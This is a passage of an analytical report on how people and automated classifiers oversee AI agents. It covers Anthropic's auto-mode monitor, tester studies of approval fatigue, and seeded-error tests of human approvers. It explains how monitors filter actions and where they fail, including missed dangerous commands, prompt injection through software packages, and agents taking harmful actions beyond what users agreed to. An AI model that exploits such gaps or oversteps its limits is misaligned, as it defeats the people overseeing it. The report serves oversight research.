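One request an hour is a modest assumption. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, or about 45 per agent per hour. If a person spent 40 seconds on each, Anthropic would need almost 15,000 reviewers working at any moment, one for every two agents.

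Anthropic uses software instead. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports the same figure. At a billion decisions a month, that is roughly 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day, which is about the number of requests the operations desk handles. One person could review a day's blocks in just under eight hours at 40 seconds each.

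A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people. One full-time reviewer could spend 45 minutes on each.

Human review is practical here only because software selects what people see, and the block rate doesn't show how well it does this. One block in 47,000 could mean that the agents seldom try anything harmful or that the monitor misses most of their harmful attempts. Reviewing work afterwards also allows harm to continue until someone notices. In March 2026, an agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*.

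### What people do with hundreds of prompts

Most users of AI agents supervise a handful of them, so they can at least try to answer every request. The most detailed data on how they respond comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users of Claude Code accepted 97% of its permission prompts, which ask about single actions such as running a command, but only 61% of its plans.

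The gap suggests that people review plans more critically, but it doesn't prove that they ignore the prompts. Most commands are routine, so a careful reviewer would accept nearly all of them. People may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another way to do the job.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that they don't want to review commands one by one. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule letting some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed every such command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad, such as allowing anything written in Python. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Also, 62% had used a mode that bypasses permissions or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

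The 97% acceptance rate therefore covers only the prompts that people hadn't already switched off. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, experienced users use automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more, so fewer prompts don't necessarily mean less supervision.

#### The study of 1,053 testers

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

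The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, the lower catch rate used earlier to calculate when a review is worthwhile. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more requests. The decline is also fast, because the operations desk handles 50 prompts in less than an hour.

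Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated classifier behind Claude Code's "auto mode", which reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937, or 89%, and its block rate didn't change with the length of the session. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and they rejected six that it had allowed. These counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
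|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person, the classifier or both stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. If they had caught the classifier's misses as often as they caught everything else, they would have rejected about 16. Some commands were probably hard for both the testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous, which makes a person less useful as a backup.

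### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic was testing its own product, which it was about to make the default, and it used clearly dangerous commands. A classifier built to block destructive actions should do well on those. An independent study with less obvious commands might find a smaller gap, but a difference of 75 percentage points is unlikely to disappear.

The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. A developer who could lose her only copy of a database might read the prompt more carefully. She would also know things about her project that a hired tester couldn't, such as which server holds customers' data and what she meant by an instruction.

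That knowledge matters because the classifier sometimes misjudges what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and she can tell at once whether she meant that. The testers hadn't set the project's goals, so the study measured people who lacked this knowledge, which is their main advantage.

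Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in their sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the size of either group. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start. Following the same people through several planted commands would separate the effect of fatigue from these differences, but people who catch one may become suspicious of the rest.

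The study also didn't measure how many sound commands the testers rejected, so its results don't allow a full comparison of how well people and the classifier distinguish good commands from bad. In the earlier article, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use in May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

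Because the comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, it doesn't show how often harm occurs in each mode. If the system flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in 6.3 manual sessions per 100,000 and 7.2 in auto mode, which reverses the order. These flagging rates are invented, but they are compatible with the published percentages.

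Users also choose the mode, so if they switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions will contain more harm even if manual approval is safer. At least one developer at a company that uses auto mode does this for work on live systems.

#### What a less tired person could add

The figure of 943 applies to someone who reviews a stream of mostly routine prompts. A reviewer who caught 70% of the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed would raise the combined catch rate to about 97%. But she wouldn't know in advance which commands those were, so she would have to review everything the classifier allowed, and the volume would tire her again.

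A human reviewer adds more when a rule, rather than the classifier's judgement, determines which actions she reviews. For example, if she reviews every deletion from the backup, she can catch a bad one that the classifier considered safe. The study therefore supports removing people from the review of routine commands, but it provides little evidence about how useful they are for reviewing a few important ones.

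### The automated reviewer

Auto mode follows from these findings. It lets the AI read files and edit them inside the project without a check by the classifier, because reading can't change anything and developers can usually reverse an edit. Narrow rules that the user has set still apply, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any command through.

The classifier reviews the remaining actions in two stages. A quick filter that errs towards blocking checks them first, and a slower model reconsiders whatever the filter would block. In Anthropic's tests, the second stage reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions missed among the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

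The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands either, which keeps out malicious instructions hidden in a web page or file. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of the job the agent is trying to cancel.

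When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to bypass the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no one is there to approve actions, as in an automated job, it stops.

At a false block rate of 0.4%, a session would have about 20 false blocks in 5,000 reviewed actions. Three blocks in a row are more likely to mean that the agent keeps trying something the classifier doesn't allow. The person who then takes over may not have looked at the session for hours, which is the problem Bainbridge described. This person would need to see what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier blocked it, as well as the next command.

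#### The remaining 11%

In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, than about accidents.

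Anthropic reports that no deliberate attack succeeded in one outside firm's test of auto mode, but that the classifier missed some attacks in another firm's test. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch a second package that steals data, and doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

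Whether 11% is acceptable depends partly on how much more the agents do. The testers missed 910 commands and the classifier missed 116, about one-eighth as many. If agents attempted eight times as many dangerous actions because nobody had to approve each one, about as many would get through as before. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. That doesn't mean it attempts nine times as many dangerous actions, but a company should measure the harm that gets through as well as the percentage caught.

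At the operations desk, a classifier with these rates would block about five of the six unsound proposals in a shift and two or three of the 594 sound ones. The approver could examine eight blocked actions thoroughly. About two unsound actions would still go ahead every three shifts, and she would never see a request for them.

#### From Claude Code to other products

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week. Those apps will no longer ask the user to approve each action. Safe actions will go ahead, and when the system blocks a risky one, Claude will look for another way to do the task. The published results come from coding, so they may not apply to an agent that writes emails or manages a calendar, where the wrong action can look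 ordinary.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review, according to Anthropic. Vorwerck describes a prototype built at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, that sent each pending action to a small AI model. The model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and passed anything sensitive to a person.

Nuro's prototype asked a person about every sensitive action, whereas auto mode usually tells the agent to find another way before asking a person. At 600 proposals a shift, the prototype would send the approver about 60 requests, or 40 minutes of work. That would leave her time to check them properly and keep her familiar with what the agents are doing. Auto mode interrupts her less, but an agent looking for another way may find one that she would also have refused. Nuro's engineer dropped the prototype when auto mode became available.

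### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Anthropic responds to careless approval by asking people less often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that developers should instead take the needs of the person overseeing an agent as seriously as the agent's abilities.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, checking its output and foreseeing side effects, all from a stream of text that arrives faster than she can read it. Under that load she falls back on quick judgements. Over time, she also loses skills she no longer practises, as Bainbridge warned.

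Developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users accept whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users will then be less likely to read carefully, so their next approvals will be an even poorer guide to quality.

Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's tester study fits the claim that attention declines within a session. The claim about skills rests mostly on studies of other kinds of automation, studies of people who write or learn with AI, and developers' self-reports. It fits what happened to the Patriot officers, but nobody has followed approvers for years to see whether they get worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and cite no agent in which it has occurred.

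They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't rule it out. Air traffic controllers have learned the weaknesses of their tools, although they had years of practice with tools that changed slowly.

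Like Anthropic, Mitchell and colleagues recommend limiting which actions need approval, using automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, and letting people review related changes together. They differ in also wanting companies to protect people's ability to judge what remains, and suggest enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and approvers who don't benefit from the output they approve. Auto mode provides none of these. If a company adopts it without them, its staff will get fewer chances to practise and will see mainly the cases that the software couldn't resolve.

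### Which decisions are left to people

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier article, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully.

The users in Vorwerck's article have each decided what to let Claude do without their review. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they show what some satisfied users do but can't establish how well it works. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, turns auto mode off for work on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. The engineer at Nuro runs all his own coding in auto mode, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he reads each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the classifier approve emails or messages to other people.

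People seem to contribute most as reviewers when they are judging whether an action is what they want, and least when they have to spot a dangerous command among 50 ordinary ones. A badly judged message to a colleague, for example, may break no rule that a classifier could enforce, but the sender knows what she wants to say and how the recipient will take it. Users also know what they want from a plan, and they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed.

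People also decide which servers and accounts the classifier should trust, which actions it must always block and which exceptions to allow. Engineers at Nuro, for instance, have blocked the most dangerous deletion commands altogether. Such a decision applies to thousands of later actions, so it deserves far more than 40 seconds of review and, ideally, a second reviewer.

At the operations desk, the approver could stop reviewing requests for disk clean-ups and server restarts. She would still review deletions of records that a contract may protect, large or unusual refunds, and anything the classifier has blocked repeatedly. Someone also has to decide when to stop the agents altogether, and needs the authority to do it without asking the team whose work depends on them.

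## Testing whether approvers catch errors

Once a company has decided which actions people should still review, it needs to know whether they catch the bad ones. Its logs already contain the approval rate, but that is a poor guide. At the operations desk, where 1% of proposals are unsound, three approvers might compare like this:

| Approver | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99% | 100% |
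| Catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of sound proposals | About 94% | 70% |
| Rejects 3% of proposals at random | 97% | 3% |

If the company judged approvers by how close their acceptance rate came to 99%, the approver who rejects at random would look better than the one who catches 70% of errors. Setting a target would make matters worse, because an approver told to accept at least 96% of proposals can comply by checking fewer of them.

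The company could instead audit a random sample of approved actions. This finds real errors, but slowly. An approver who catches 70% lets through about 1.8 unsound actions in a shift, among roughly 566 approvals. To find ten of them, auditors would need to investigate more than 3,000 approvals. It is quicker to plant known errors and count how many the approver rejects.

### Running a seeded-error test

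The best source of seeded errors is mistakes that agents have actually made, because invented ones tend to be too easy to spot. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that review research papers, with 100 planted errors, ten to a paper. The first errors were so basic that the models found them immediately. Making good ones meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a key measure was calculated. Similarly, a tester could take a request to delete a file and leave out that the backup no longer holds a copy.

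The test errors also have to resemble those that reach the approver, which may be the hardest to catch. In face recognition, software proposes that two photographs show the same person and a reviewer checks the match. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that even untrained reviewers could spot false matches. But their detection rate fell by more than half when the software used its strictest threshold, at which it wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in 100,000. Presumably the strangers it still matches look very alike. If a classifier already blocks the obvious errors at the operations desk, a test full of obvious errors would overstate how well the approver catches the errors that reach her.

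One solution is to plant the errors before the classifier sees them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends measuring the share of seeded flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the staff identify. Suppose a company plants 100 errors, the classifier blocks 80, and the approver rejects 12 of the remaining 20. She catches 60% of the errors that reach her, and together they catch 92% of the total. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for safety, has seeded failures to test the automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex. According to the paper, nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

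Approving a seeded error must do no harm. The software that carries out approved actions should have a list of the seeded requests and block them even when someone approves them. The company should test this block with harmless requests first. Someone on each shift should also know about the test, and the company should tell approvers soon after they answer that the request was seeded. Otherwise, an approver who thinks she has caught an attack may start disconnecting servers, and one who thinks she has deleted a folder may tell a customer that it is gone.

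Staff should know that tests take place but not when. Seeded errors should appear at random times throughout the shift, since an approver may do worse after many requests, as Anthropic's testers appeared to. Two seeded errors a shift would produce 60 test cases in 30 shifts and raise the share of unsound proposals only from 1% to about 1.3%.

The company needs to decide before the test what counts as a catch. An approver who rejects a planted deletion because she dislikes its timing has stopped it by luck, so the form should ask for a reason. What an approver does about an error also matters more than whether she notices it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they revised their own ratings only slightly more often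 when the AI was wrong (21%) than when it was right (17%).

*EduPanel* reports a false alarm rate as well as a catch rate. An approval desk also needs both, because a company that measures only the catch rate could mistake a more suspicious approver for a better one. To measure false rejections, a second reviewer can examine every real proposal that the approver rejects, preferably without knowing her decision. If she rejected 30 of the 594 sound proposals in a shift, her false rejection rate is 5%.

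### How precise the result is

Suppose that approvers catch 42 of 60 seeded errors, or 70%. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed catch rate and *n* the number of seeded errors, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 57% to 80%. The same catch rate is much less informative in a small test:

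| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40% to 89% |
| 60 | 42 | 57% to 80% |
| 240 | 168 | 64% to 75% |

Testing an approver on four times as many errors makes the interval for their catch rate about half as wide. In the example at the start, the approver who caught four of six real errors in one shift could have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 90%.

Whether 60 is enough depends on the decision. At the earlier costs of £1 for a review and £500 for a missed error, reviewing a type of action saves money if its error rate is above 0.35% when approvers catch 57% of errors, or above 0.25% when they catch 80%. At both ends of the interval, server changes, with an error rate of 0.6%, are worth reviewing and disk clean-ups, at 0.1%, are not, so more testing wouldn't change either decision.

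Comparing two versions of an approval screen requires far more seeded errors. If approvers caught 42 of 60 with the old screen and 48 of 60 with the new one, the observed improvement would be ten percentage points, but the 95% interval would run from a loss of about five points to a gain of 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 70% to 80%, the company would need about 290 seeded errors with each screen.

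These calculations treat the errors as independent. If the 60 errors in a test are 20 copies each of three originals, the results are little evidence of whether approvers would catch a fourth kind. No formula can correct for unrealistic errors.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a search target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of the targets in laboratory searches where 10% of images or fewer contain one. Targets are much rarer in many real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening, whereas half the images in a typical laboratory search contain a target.

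The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. The only one that increased detection was a burst of trials in which targets were common and people were told whether they were right, and it also increased false alarms. An approval screen that disables its buttons for five seconds may therefore help less than its designer hopes.

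Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If approvers miss errors for the same reason, shorter review sessions might help them more than a reminder to be careful.

#### Why seeding can flatter the result

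Seeding errors makes them more common, so a test can improve the performance it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, demonstrated this with simple letter searches. In their first experiment, students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L, and 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. For some students, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials through a session, each containing a T and followed by feedback. These probes raised the share of trials with a T to 25%, and those students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials too.

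In a later experiment, 81 people looked for either a T or an O. One of the two letters appeared in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%:

| Target | Found without probes | Found with probes |
|---|---|---|
| The letter in most of the probes | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter in few of the probes | 66.9% | 69.9% |

The second increase was small enough to be due to chance. Using eye tracking, Becker and colleagues found that probes drew people's gaze towards shapes resembling the common probe. The probes helped even without feedback, apparently by making the target seem more common. Feedback improved performance further.

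A company could therefore overestimate its approvers in two ways. It might seed many errors for a month, measure a good catch rate and stop, after which approvers would gradually miss more again. Or it might seed only wrong refunds, which approvers would learn to look for, and assume they catch bad deletions equally well.

The company can reduce the first problem by seeding few errors and never stopping, because it then measures approvers under their normal working conditions. To reduce the second, it can vary the errors and use some kinds only occasionally. It can also check the catch rate for seeded errors against the real errors that audits uncover. It is uncertain how much of this carries over to approval, since recognising a letter is very different from realising that a deletion breaks a contract.

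### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

Airports have run a permanent seeded-error test for years. Real bombs and guns rarely pass through a checkpoint, so a system called threat image projection inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of them into the images of passengers' bags. When a security screener spots one, the system immediately shows that it was fake. Many countries require such a system. At many airports covered by EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

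For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 professional screeners to rate how realistic 600 of these images were. The images came from a European airport where screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. The sample deliberately included extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that 34% of images had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of packed bags.

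Screeners who learn to recognise fake images can score well without getting better at finding weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions a report that baggage screeners missed as many as 95% of targets. This is a good reason not to read the 88% hit rate as the chance of catching a smuggler, but it doesn't prove that fake images inflate the score, because the two figures come from different tests. An approver could likewise spot a seeded request if it names a server that doesn't exist or has no matching entry in the agent's log.

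There is some evidence that the projected images improve screening as well as measuring it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports using the system, compared with airports without it, and screeners found the work more engaging. But performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how well the system works.

Riz à Porta and colleagues also calculated a miss rate for each fictional threat by dividing the number of times screeners had missed it in a year by the number of times it had appeared. If an approval desk did the same for each seeded error, it could tell whether an approver had a low score because she was careless or because she happened to get the difficult errors.

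Deciding which approvers must retrain also requires a lot of data. If the minimum catch rate is 70%, an approver who catches 80% of errors in the long run has about a 9% chance of scoring below the minimum on a test of 20 errors.

### When the work looks fine

A seeded error can also show at what point checking breaks down. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom realised only when something went wrong that they had stopped checking. The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent, which wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read the code, change it, run it with their own examples or question the agent about it. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned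 that these checks covered only basic functions.

Each participant had two tasks of each kind:

| Condition | The agent's code | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Passed |
| Silent defect | Wrong in a less obvious way | Passed |
| Blatant defect | Wrong | Failed, with a comment explaining the problem |

One silent defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

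Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight was how confident participants were in the final code and how thoroughly they thought they had checked it, each rated from 1 to 5. Behavioural oversight was what they did to check it, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight was whether they found and fixed the defect. Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, a watch recorded heart and breathing measures, and the computer recorded typing and cursor movements.

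#### How far the measures agreed

Participants readily noticed the blatant defects but fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). They were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks.

Their activity was nearly as misleading. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but much of what they did could not have exposed the defect. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 they looked into a risk that mattered for the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 tasks and misread the evidence on their screen in the other five. They fixed it in 26, and two more fixes came about in other ways.

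Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

Time was a better indicator of whether participants caught the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They may have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect after finding it, so the longer time may be a result of catching the defect as well as a cause.

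Eye tracking gave inconsistent results. Across all the silent-defect tasks, participants' eyes paused fewer times per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, their eyes paused more often when they fixed it. Heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones.

#### Using the results in a test

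The catch rate depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 noticed that another program merged two classes when one began just as the other ended. A company that planted only one of these kinds of defect would report a catch rate of 75% or 8%, depending on which it chose.

After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, and their confidence hardly changed, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because no control group went without the results.

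People also seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. Still, it may be worth leaving plenty of sound requests between seeded errors, because an approver who has just learned of one may be unusually alert for the next.

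The study's participants judged finished code, while approvers decide whether to allow an action. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so an approver who sees one error in 100 requests might be worse at catching errors. The three measures don't include how often participants rejected correct code.

### Warning signs in ordinary logs

Between tests, a company can look for signs in its logs that approvers have stopped checking. Each sign has an innocent explanation:

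| Sign | What it suggests | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Very short decision times | She didn't read the request | She may have just reviewed an almost identical one |
| No opened evidence | She took the agent's word for it | The request may have shown everything she needed |
| Long runs of identical answers | She is approving out of habit | All the proposals may have been sound |

Short decision times are the most useful of the three signals when the request is complicated, because nobody can review a list of 1,460 files in two seconds. A long run of approvals is more ambiguous, since it could come from an excellent approver or from one who isn't checking. If 1% of proposals are wrong, an approver who makes no mistakes has about a 13% chance of accepting any given 200 in a row. For an approver who catches four errors in six and wrongly rejects 2% of sound proposals, the chance is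 less than 1%.

Opening the evidence and rejecting some proposals don't prove that an approver is careful, either. A person can open a file without understanding it, as the five participants who misread their own evidence did, and someone who rejects proposals at random will also produce a plausible mix of approvals and rejections. If the company rewards staff for opening the evidence, they will open it whether or not they read it.

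Uneven attention can be a good sign. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which is less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the AI's known weaknesses. An approver with well-calibrated trust would do the same. The company can use the logs to decide where to seed errors next, but it can learn whether the approver catches those errors only from her responses to them.

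### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards can't remove. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse what the system does. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors. Being alert to automation bias also doesn't guarantee that overseers will resist it, as the trial of trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

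These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 12 months later than before, on 2 August 2028, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An agent that clears disks on an order-processing server probably isn't high-risk under the act, but one that ranks job applicants may well be.

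Laws elsewhere also tend to specify the approver's authority and not her performance, so an approver who accepts everything would satisfy a rule that she must make the final decision. A 2025 article from the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) gives two examples. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases. Washington State's law on facial recognition requires "meaningful human review", essentially meaning review by someone with the authority to change the decision. According to the article, most such rules evaluate the algorithm as if no person were involved.

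#### Green's criticism

Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm if people can't do the required checking. The rules then create a "false sense of security" and make it easier to adopt a faulty system. They also let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the system does, because a person approved each decision. At the operations desk, for example, the company could blame the approver for a lost archive even though it had given her 600 requests a shift.

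The findings on missed errors support Green's premise in many settings, but they don't show that oversight must fail everywhere. Detection rates vary with the error, the display and the reviewer's experience, and a company can measure them. Under Green's remedy, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical support for its proposed oversight before adopting one. The justification would then need democratic review and approval. A seeded-error test can provide part of the empirical support if the agency runs it before adoption and with a realistic number of cases.

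Institutions can also avoid making the approver solely responsible for catching errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. One person corrects single outputs as they appear, others watch performance over weeks and redesign the system or the work, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. A poor catch rate then gives the second group a reason to reduce the number of requests or improve the screen, not just retrain the approver. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions that help locate the fault. An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own state, which fatigue can weaken, and the motivation to do the job properly.

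Some harms can't be tested with seeded errors. If an agent unfairly rejects slightly more applicants from one group than from another, each rejection may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of decisions. A tester can't plant that pattern in a single request, so the second layer has to include a check of the totals. Seeded errors also don't test whether a person could take over when an agent fails completely, which requires a separate drill.

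Green's criticism still applies to an organisation that measures a catch rate of 13.6% and changes nothing. To address it, the organisation has to decide in advance what it will do after a bad result. For example, if approvers catch fewer than half of the seeded deletions, agents could lose permission to delete files until approvers do better on a new test. Somebody outside the team that benefits from the agents should run the test and have the authority to enforce that rule. Green's proposal would add public review for government agencies. Private companies have no direct equivalent, although *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* argues that AI developers should disclose how reliably their monitors and reviewers together catch problems, so that policymakers can judge the risk.
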